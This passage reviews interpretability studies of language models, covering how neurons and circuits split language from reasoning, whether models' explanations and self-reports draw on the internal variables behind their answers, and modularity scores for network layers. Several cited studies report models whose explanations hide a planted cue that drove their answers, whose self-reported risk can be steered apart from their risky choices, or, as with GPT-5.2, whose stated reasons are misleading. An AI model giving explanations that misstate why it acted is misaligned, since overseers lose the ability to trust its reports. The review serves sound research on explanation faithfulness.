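For the ablations, they ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of another task's neurons with their values from the alternative prompt. The table shows the average results for the six models. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after ablating neurons found for a task in the domain named on the left.

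| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

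Every domain fits the prediction, although the difference between the two losses for social reasoning is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Eight of the formal tasks are also close variants of one another. Each asks for either addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words.

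Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.001/1.999 = 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap across domains is small, but it is about 60 times what chance would produce. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 116 of them at an index of 3.0% and about 457 at 12.9%, while two random sets would share about two. The top neurons lie mostly in the middle and later layers, which makes chance overlap more likely, but even if they all lay in one third of the network, the index expected by chance would be only 0.15%.

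The gap between 12.9% and 3.0% supports the claim that neurons follow domains, but 3.0% is still well above 0.05%, so the domains are far from independent. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help turn a decision into a word, whatever its subject.

The separation also depends on how many neurons count as a task's own.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance |
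|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Among the top 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as tasks from the same domain. Han and colleagues conclude that the neurons with the largest effects are the most specialised, while weaker ones serve several domains. Ablations in a model with 32 billion weights support this. With each domain weighted equally, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points on tasks from the same domain and by 2.0 points on tasks from other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

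### Does the pattern come from the prompts?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the neurons might reflect a prompt's topic rather than the ability it requires. Han and colleagues tested this with two controls.

The first repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The four-way division in the larger models therefore doesn't follow from the prompts alone. But a model that ignores the changed word fails before any reasoning begins, so the division could still come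 from representing what that word means rather than from reasoning about it.

The other control measured how similar the tasks' prompts were. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and, separately, by each of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. They compared each set of clusters with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of the other measures, which used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), scored 0.39.

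Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap in a regression that controlled for similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the similarity measures but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, so similar meaning probably explains part of the overlap. Han and colleagues set the number of clusters to four, so the clustering score of 0.78 doesn't show that the data naturally form four clusters.

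The prompt format could also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. A more direct control would keep the material the same and change only the task.

### The same sum with and without the calculation

Kisako and colleagues used this kind of control to compare language and arithmetic in five models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. Two tasks require the same calculation in different notation, with the model working out "2 × 1 + 3" in one and "two times one plus three" in the other. Another task uses the same expression but requires no calculation, because the model only has to write the expression out in words.

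They found a circuit of edges for each task and measured how well it supported the other tasks. The table gives the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B when each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out a sum | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
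| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

Notation made little difference. The circuit for sums written in words supported sums written in digits as well as the circuit for digits did. This is good evidence that the circuits reflect more than how the sums are written.

The effect of removing the calculation is less clear. The circuit for writing out a sum scored 0.48 on calculating it, 80% of the score of the calculation's own circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a circuit of fixed size can include edges that writing out doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuit that reproduced 85% of the behaviour, the writing-out circuit transferred less well to calculation. The high score may also be because they searched for circuits using only the first word of the answer. To write out "2 × 1 + 3", the circuit then only has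 to bring the number 2 to the output, and calculation needs that number too.

The separation between grammar and arithmetic was also uneven. In Qwen3-8B, arithmetic circuits did not support subject-verb agreement, but the agreement circuit scored 0.24 on sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, transfer between agreement and sums in digits was about 0.25 in both directions, while in Gemma-2-2B it was close to zero or negative. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of this support any set of edges could provide.

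Kisako and colleagues also looked for a shared ability to parse the nested structure of sentences and arithmetic expressions. One task was to identify which term to calculate first in "6 + 2 × 5". Another was to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. The expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit.

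This is evidence against a common parser for these two tasks. However, the expression circuit scored only 0.24 on ordinary sums, so the model may not do arithmetic by parsing the expressions. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the model may use a set of heuristics instead. If so, there may be no general arithmetic parser that language processing could share.

### Grammar tasks with little in common

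Hanna and colleagues found less support for the other half of the prediction, that tasks within a domain share structure. They compared five formal linguistic tasks with five functional ones in five models of 2 to 8 billion weights. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and making plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included tracking objects in boxes and naming capital cities.

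Each task's circuit was the smallest set of edges that reproduced 85% of the behaviour. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for one of each. The method can detect closely related tasks, since the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country had an index of 0.43. But it found no single set of edges that handled grammar in general.

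Running one task on another task's circuit separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the groups. When Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits supported them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. They argue that faithfulness is informative because it gives more weight to important edges. The medians are low even within each group, so a circuit for one formal task typically works poorly on another.

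The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference between the results of Han and colleagues and those of Hanna and colleagues. Han and colleagues' language tasks overlapped ten times as much with one another as with other domains, but five of the eight test agreement, and three of those test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also finds shared units for agreement. Hanna and colleagues used a more varied set of tasks, so their result is a better guide to whether grammar as a whole has its own part of the network.

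### Units that prefer sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the units that responded more strongly and consistently to the sentences. Setting the top 1% of units to zero destroyed the models' language. One model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but gave the usual ending when they zeroed the same number of random units instead.

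The method worked less well for other abilities. The researchers used similar contrasts to find units for reasoning and for social inference. Removing the reasoning units did significantly more damage than removing random units in only three of ten models, and removing the social inference units did so in only four of ten.

Even the language result doesn't establish that the model has a separate language system. Damaging these units made the model produce gibberish, which shows that it needs them for language. But a model that produces gibberish would fail any test that requires writing, so the damage doesn't show whether other abilities need the units too. The units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but the model could still use them for all three.

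Hanna and colleagues also object that a search for large differences in activation is likely to select outliers. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by ranking units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference in activation by its variability. Large activations alone don't raise a unit's rank, but an outlier that responded consistently to sentences could still reach the top 1%. Removing other units with equally large activations would therefore be a better control than removing random ones.

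### Why whole components seem less specific

Li and Subramani found low specificity for whole components, but language and reasoning could still use separate neurons within those components. One model that Han and colleagues studied has 64 MLP blocks with 27,648 neurons each, so the top 0.1% of neurons is 1,769, or about 28 per block. Two tasks could each use 28 neurons in every block without sharing any. Their overlap would be 100% measured in blocks and 0% measured in neurons, and removing the blocks would disable both tasks.

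Comparing smaller parts of the model isn't enough to reveal the domains. Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison with single neurons and found low overlap almost everywhere, including between grammar tasks. Their neuron circuits had to include much more than 0.1% of the model to reproduce the behaviour. Han and colleagues selected only the neurons with the largest effects. In their results, these neurons are also the most specialised.

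The results also depend on how a study combines scores across prompts. Suppose a task has 1,000 prompts, and one neuron scores 0.1 on every prompt while another scores 5 on 40 prompts and 0 on the rest. Their totals are 100 and 200, so the method of Han and colleagues ranks the second neuron higher, even though it scores 0 on 96% of prompts. A high overlap between two arithmetic tasks could therefore come partly from neurons that respond to particular numbers occurring in both. Li and Subramani kept only neurons that their method selected for at least half of the prompts, which would exclude the second neuron.

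Larger models might also be more specialised. The smallest model in the study by Han and colleagues has 24 billion weights, while the studies that found weaker divisions used models with at most 13 billion. But specialisation doesn't increase steadily with size across their six models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains is 3.5 in the smallest, 5.9 in one with 32 billion weights and 4.3 in the largest. Applying their procedure to smaller models that can solve the same tasks would show whether size matters below 24 billion weights.

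Finally, "reasoning" can be too broad a category. Han and colleagues point out that the functional tasks in earlier work combine abilities that depend on different brain networks. If language models divide these abilities in a similar way, the average overlap among functional tasks should be low.

### What a minimal pair cancels

Because patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, it can miss some that the model needs. Suppose the model's preference for the right answer is

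m = g × d,

where g is 1 on every prompt, and d is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the alternative. The attribution score (change in activation times gradient) is (1 − (−1)) × 1 = 2 for d, but (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 for g. Yet setting g to zero makes m zero on both prompts, so the model can no longer choose. If every task had its own d and they all used the same g, the measured overlap would be zero.

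The same problem affects the main ablations by Han and colleagues. "Ali just won" and "Ali just lost" have the same grammar, so neurons that process grammar should have similar activations on both prompts. Replacing one prompt's activations with the other's changes little, even if the model needs those neurons to process the question. So the loss of only 0.5 points on other domains after ablating language neurons is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on them.

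Han and colleagues avoided this problem in the model with 32 billion weights by setting neurons to zero. Removing language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on tasks in other domains, which is better evidence of separation. But the model could still do most of the language tasks, so its reasoning may have relied on the language processing that remained.

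The smaller losses also change how we should interpret the main results. For physical reasoning in the same model, replacing activations with those from the alternative prompt lowered the within-domain score by 14.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by only 3.7. Most of the 14.9-point drop reflects how strongly the neurons can push the model towards the wrong answer, not how badly it performs without them.

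A larger ablation had a more visible effect. Han and colleagues set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero and asked the model how heat affects a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors without its language neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics without its physical-reasoning neurons. These results fit the pattern of a double dissociation, but they come from answers to a single question.

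Brain scans that compare sentences with invented words have the same limitation. As Hanna and colleagues explain, the visual regions that people need for reading respond to both, so the comparison excludes them. It helps find what is specific to language but can't show everything that reading requires. For language models, a researcher could compare each reasoning problem with a scrambled version of the same words. This comparison would include the neurons that process the problem's grammar. If those neurons matched the ones found for grammar tasks, the overlap between language and reasoning would be well above 1%.

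## Whether answers, explanations and self-reports use the same internal variables

If grammar and reasoning depend on partly different neurons, a language model might describe its reasoning fluently without using the variables that guided that reasoning. Explaining an answer is a second computation. It may reuse the variable that decided the answer, or it may produce a plausible reason from the question and answer alone.

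In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether an explanation depends on the variable that decided the answer or only on the answer itself. Suppose a variable c decides the answer y, so that y = c. Because c and y always match, the explanation is the same in both cases. A researcher can separate them by changing c while holding y fixed, since the explanation will then change only if it depends on c.

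### Noise and important words

Early measurements didn't separate the two variables in this way. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a language model with 220 million weights, to write an answer and then an explanation. Some questions needed common sense, and others asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

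The *robustness equivalence* test adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, then compares the noise levels at which answers and explanations break down. If one output breaks down at a much lower noise level than the other, the mechanisms behind them can't be closely connected. The test scores explanations by how much they improve a separate model's accuracy at finding the right answer.

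When asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a reasonable explanation with noise of variance up to 15. At a variance of 20, it produced neither a valid answer nor a valid explanation. Answers and explanations degraded at similar noise levels in all the datasets.

If answers and explanations fail together when noise is added to the input, that is weak evidence of sharing, because two unrelated mechanisms would also fail together once the question became unreadable. The score for explanations also has a problem. Even without noise, T5's explanations lowered the separate model's accuracy by 0.9 to 6.2 points, while explanations written by people raised it by 7.8 to 21.3 points.

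*Feature-importance agreement* compares which input words matter to each output. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored every word by how strongly a small change in its vector would affect the logits of the answer, and did the same for the explanation. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words with the highest scores for one output, retrained the model on the masked text and tested the other output. Masking these words worsened the other output more than masking random words did, whichever output the scores came from.

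Two outputs can depend on the same word for different reasons. In "Nine dogs chases seven cats", "nine" matters to the sum because it is one of the numbers, and to the grammar because it goes with a plural subject. T5 also wrote its answer first, so a word that changed the answer could change the explanation even if the explanation depended only on the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat both properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

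They also examined a design that guarantees a connection between explanation and answer, in which one model writes the explanation and another has to answer from it without seeing the question. On the common-sense questions, a model that saw only a human-written explanation and the answer choices was 5.6 to 12.2 points less accurate than one that also saw the question.

### A cause planted in the question

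The preprint *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) changes the cause of an answer while holding the answer fixed. Each multiple-choice question begins with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always a wrong option. Running the same question with and without this cue shows how much the cue affects the answer.

| Model | Increase in how often the model chose X | Explanations that mentioned the cue |
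|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less |

The cue was clearly a major cause of the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue most often when it had resisted it, in 16.7% of those cases, compared with 3.1% when it had followed it. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer ones might have mentioned the cue more often. Eftekharizadeh found eight mentions that the automatic detector had missed, seven of them in explanations that the limit had cut short.

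The cue may affect which reasons the model gives even when the explanation doesn't mention it. To test for this, Eftekharizadeh writes X into the prompt as the model's answer and asks why it chose X. The cue names X in one version and a different wrong option, X′, in the other. Because the written answer is the same in both, a difference between the explanations can't come from the answer alone.

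### Attribution and transported activations

Eftekharizadeh then tests three kinds of evidence that researchers often cite to argue that a model uses a variable. Each has its own control, which matches the intervention's size and procedure as closely as possible but removes the cue's identity.

Attribution ranks a model's components by how much of the cue's effect they carry. A component can rank highly simply because the model uses it to write any text, so the control is an equal number of random components of the same type in the same layers. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answers, 2.85 times as much as the random ones did.

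The results for explanations were less stable. The top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones in one set of questions, but 1.85 times as much in a separate set, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also only 0.57 times its spread, where the minimum was again 2. A failure like this could mean that many components carry the cue's effect, or that the effect is too small for the method to locate.

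Transport copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. A change in the explanation doesn't by itself show that the model used the copied information, because almost any activation from another run can disturb the output. The control therefore copies activations from a run in which the cue named X′ instead.

The original activations moved the output by 0.194, and the activations for X′ moved it by 0.189, so over 97% of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. When a neutral sentence of equal length served as the reference, the two cues differed by −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022). Activations from a cue that named a nonexistent option had an effect ten times as large as the real one.

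The neutral sentence fixed a mistake in an earlier version, which had deleted the cue and so shifted every later word. That version produced an effect of the expected size, but only because the word positions were misaligned.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The most precise test looks for a direction that represents which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh models the activations h for question i and cued option c as

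h_ic = α_i + β_c + ε_ic,

where α_i depends on the question, β_c on the option and ε_ic is the remainder. Subtracting the activations for one cue from those for another cancels α_i and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. A least-squares fit combines these differences across questions. If the data contain changes from option A to C and from C to E, for example, the fit can also predict the change from A to E.

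On new questions, the fitted directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance in these differences in the three larger models. To test whether the model uses a direction v of length 1, Eftekharizadeh either erases v from h or replaces h's value along v with the value it has under the other cue. He makes the edit at the last token before the answer and measures the effect on the first word of the explanation.

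The effect of an edit is

Δ = (p* − p)·u / (p′ − p)·u,

where p lists the probabilities of each possible next word before the edit, p* lists them after the edit, and p′ lists them when the cue really names X′. The vector u is the difference in log probabilities between the two cues. An edit that does as much as changing the cue has a Δ of 1.

One control uses a random direction drawn to match the typical variation of the activations. The other repeats the entire fitting procedure after scrambling each question's option labels. A direction passes if its effect is clearly different from zero, the control's effect is small, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the control's effect to the direction's effect has an upper end below 0.5.

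The largest effect came from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B, where the fit explained 95% of the variance. Δ was 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This clearly exceeded the effect of erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, so with only that control, the result would have looked positive. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of Δ, so the correct labels can account for at most about 0.11% of the effect of changing the cue.

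The size of an edit can confound such comparisons. Edits along two directions of length 1 can remove very different amounts from h, depending on how far h extends along each. In Llama-3.2-3B, edits along the scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as edits along the real ones, so larger edits don't explain why the scrambled directions worked almost as well.

The scrambled directions may still contain some information about the cue. The procedure builds them from the same activation differences as the real directions, so they can align with other directions in which cued options differ. The control is therefore good at testing whether an effect depends on the right pair of options, but it may be too strict a test of whether the explanation uses the cue at all.

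The evidence from the other two large models was no better. There was no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the value had an effect about 0.01% as large as the natural one, and it failed the comparison with the controls.

### One partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the value along the direction met all the conditions, with a Δ of 0.00047 and an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. Erasing the direction looked promising in a preliminary set of questions, where Δ was 0.0018, but it did not meet all the conditions in the final set, where Δ was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

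Differences in edit size seriously confound the positive result. The edits along the scrambled directions were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as those along the real direction, and the edits along the random directions were less than a tenth as large. If the real and scrambled directions had the same effect per unit of change, the ratio of their effects would be 0.36 to 0.39, and the real direction could meet the limit of 0.5 without being any more specific. Repeating the test with edits of equal size would show whether the result holds.

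Changing the cue from X to X′ changes both the option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the written answer. An effect could therefore come from the agreement rather than from the option named. When a model had resisted the cue, it was prompted to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests have "not established" that explanations use the cue, but doesn't rule this out. The edit changes one direction at one position, in a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. In Qwen3-1.7B and both Llama models, this was layer 2 or 3, where the activations may still mostly reflect the words of the prompt. The sentence containing the cue also remains in the prompt, so the model can still attend to it when it generates the explanation.

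If the network reread the cue while generating an explanation, the explanation could be sensitive to the right cause without reusing the state that produced the answer. The definition of Δ assumes some sensitivity to the cue, because it measures each edit against the effect of changing the cue while the written answer stays the same, and that effect can't be zero. It is unknown how much of that effect passes through the variables that decided the answer.

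### Reported risk and risky choices

A model can also describe its general tendencies without explaining any particular answer. If the same internal variable controls both how willing a model is to take risks and how willing it claims to be, changing that variable should affect both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with seven or eight billion weights.

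Two games measured behaviour. In both, a player can continue for a larger reward but risks a loss, in one by turning over cards and in the other by pumping up a balloon. Two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities, measured self-reports. The same direction was then added to the activations in all four tests, a method called steering.

The directions came from four sources, with at least two methods for each. The first was instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". The second was the model's own play. Without using any description of risk, the researchers compared activations for situations in which the model tended to turn over many cards with those in which it tended to turn over few. The third was descriptions of risk-takers, such as people who seek thrills, and the fourth was broad personality profiles that didn't mention risk.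 In most methods, the direction was the difference between the average activations in two contrasting conditions.

The researchers compared the output after adding each direction with the output after subtracting that direction. The table gives this difference in units of the standard deviation for random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the expected side.

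| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering along directions derived from descriptions and profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but never changed choices. Steering along directions derived from the model's own choices changed choices in every combination and had little effect on self-reports. Stronger steering didn't remove this difference.

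Only directions derived from instructions affected both outputs, and much of their effect on choices seems to come from a shortcut, since an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to choose a large number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions associated with quantities, task wording and answer format, the directions derived from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while those derived from the model's own choices kept 74%.

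Directions that moved choices were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-reports. Removing the directions for one output from those for the other left 92% to 102% of the steering effect. This is good evidence that the two outputs respond to different directions where the researchers added them. But perpendicular directions can still affect the same later steps. When the researchers removed related directions, including ones that move the same output, from the activations at every layer, the steering effects fell to between 32% and 61% of their original size.

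A direction derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The two games apparently share little of this representation, so there is no strong reason to expect either to share it with a questionnaire. The results also don't show that the models have a general willingness to take risks that their self-reports miss.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction for choices, B, with one for self-reports, S:

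v = (1 − β)B + sβS,

rescaled to length 1. With s = 1, the two outputs moved the same way in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite ways in 77%, so a model could choose more risk while reporting less. It was equally easy to make the two outputs of Qwen2.5-7B agree or disagree. Ministral-3-8B resisted most, reaching the intended disagreement 29 percentage points less often than the intended agreement. Resistance was greater when the direction for choices also moved self-reports slightly, which suggests a weak connection between the outputs.

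### Ratings of internal states

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared self-reports with activations before and after the request for a report. They studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights in ten-turn conversations. At each turn, they separately asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They trained probes for these four states on responses from models told to adopt contrasting states, such as happy and sad.

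Probe readings taken before the question were only weakly related to the ratings. A one-standard-deviation difference in the probe reading went with an average difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For readings taken just before the model produced its rating, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. In the cases with a clear positive relationship, readings from before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings, and readings from after it explained 13.6%.

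Asking the model for a rating changed its activations, shifting the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary message. Asking about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. A probe that matches a rating may therefore describe the state the model forms to answer the question, not the state the question is about.

Steering gives some evidence that the connection is causal. Adding a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. However, the rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only nine of the 32, and guessing among the four probes would give eight on average. A more sensitive comparison, though, favoured the matching probe over shuffled assignments. In a control test on two small models, steering along the intended direction had a larger effect than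 all 20 random directions in only four of eight cases.

A model's stated confidence in an answer could come from a state formed while it was answering, or from assessing the completed answer as another reader would. To test this, a researcher could record activations before the model receives a request for its confidence, find a direction in them that predicts whether the answer is right, and change the activations along that direction while keeping the written answer fixed. If this shifts the stated confidence more than the same change along directions fitted to scrambled labels, the confidence depends on a state that was present before the request.

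Models have access to some of their internal states. Martorell and Bianchi cite experiments by Lindsey in which models sometimes detected concepts he had added to their activations. But this doesn't establish that models' ordinary explanations use the variables that produce their ordinary answers.

### Signs of self-knowledge

If models have useful information about their own decisions, their explanations should help people predict what the models will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation.

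Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove six of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

A plausible explanation could help with prediction regardless of its source, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, but the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the useful information was therefore available to a model with no access to the original model's activations.

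The remaining advantage suggests self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that an explanation reuses the state behind a particular answer. A model that usually gives great weight to a patient's age may use age to make a diagnosis, then independently mention age when asked what could justify it. The explanation would help predict the model's next answer because the same tendency affects both. The researchers also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and an explanation that came first could have influenced the answer.

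Some explanations were misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. For ten of the models, between about 6% and 15% of the examined explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

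In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught models to describe the results of internal experiments. One task was to predict whether patching an activation would change an answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Another was to predict the effect of removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The table gives the proportion of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were completely correct.

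| Model making the prediction | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own results better than Llama did. Before training, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, which fits the tendency of models not to mention such causes. In a third task, describing what activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, models of the same family also did better than an unrelated one. But the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), so similar representations may matter more than being the same model.

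Training also changes which computation counts as the model's own. Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to describe the original, which they kept fixed. In the hint task, the copy could work out its answers with and without the hint and compare them. That would use the weights that produce answers, but it would be a new calculation rather than a reading of the cause of an earlier answer. To test whether a trained model has learned to read such causes, researchers could plant one and change its internal representation while keeping the answer fixed.

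### Producing and checking a fact

Another pair of outputs comes from asking a model to produce a fact and asking it to verify one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition.

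When Davidson and colleagues replaced an old answer with a new one in the training data, the models began to produce the new answer, but many still accepted the old one as correct too. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

A model that produces one answer but also accepts another could still be using a single store of facts for production and verification. Suppose it holds one strength for each possible answer. It produces the strongest answer and, when asked to verify an answer, accepts any with a strength above 1. If a new answer has a strength of 3 and the old one has a strength of 2, the model produces only the new answer but accepts both. If further training reduces the correct answer's strength to 1.5 and a rival has a strength of 1.8, the model still accepts the correct answer but no longer produces it.

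Agreement between the outputs wouldn't show that they share internal variables either, because two separate stores trained on the same sentences could both contain the right answer. Davidson and colleagues measured only behaviour. A direct test would be to find a change to a model's activations that makes it produce the new cure instead of the old one, then make the same change while the model verifies each cure. If producing and verifying a cure use the same stored strength, the change should also make the model more likely to accept the new cure and less likely to accept the old one.

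## What makes a network share or separate its functions

A researcher who compares producing a fact with verifying it chooses those two functions in advance. A score for a whole layer that doesn't depend on such a choice helps researchers study why some networks separate their functions and others don't. The usual score is modularity, Q, which Girvan and Newman developed for finding clusters in graphs.

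### Scoring a whole layer

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, apply Q to the units of a layer. They compute a similarity for every pair of units, then search for the division into clusters that maximises

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²).

Here e_c is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between units of cluster c. The term a_c is the share that belongs to the units of c when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two units. If similarity were distributed among pairs at random in proportion to the units' shares, a_c² of it would lie inside the cluster, so Q measures how much the similarity within clusters exceeds chance.

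Suppose a layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do units 3 and 4, and the other four pairs each have a similarity of 0.1. The total is 2.2, of which 1.8 lies within the two clusters, and each cluster has half the total. Q is therefore 1.8/2.2 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.32. With no similarity between the clusters, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two equal clusters. If all six pairs were equally similar, no division would give a higher Q than a single cluster, which gives 0.

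The result depends on how similarity is defined. *Upstream* measures compare what drives two units, using either the covariance of their activations or their sensitivity to small changes in the input. *Downstream* measures compare what the units affect, using either the sensitivity of the outputs to each unit or the second derivative of the error, which shows how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the other. Lange and colleagues used each of the four with and without rescaling, giving eight measures.

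The two families of measures can group the same units in conflicting ways. Suppose units 1 and 2 both hold an object's colour and units 3 and 4 both hold its shape, where colour and shape are independent. Output A adds units 1 and 3, and output B adds units 2 and 4. Covariance gives the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while output sensitivity gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each division has a Q of 0.5 by its own measure and −0.5 by the other. Both outputs use colour and shape, but removing units 1 and 3 would destroy A and spare B, so the output-sensitivity clusters predict the effect of damage here.

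Lange and colleagues trained over 300 networks to recognise handwritten digits. The clusters usually agreed within each family of measures but agreed little between the two families, although the researchers had expected all eight measures to agree. The two families also agreed little in wider and deeper networks. The mismatch remained when each measure's clusters were scored on the other measures' similarities, so it doesn't come only from many divisions being nearly as good as the best one. Training only slightly increased the agreement between the two families.

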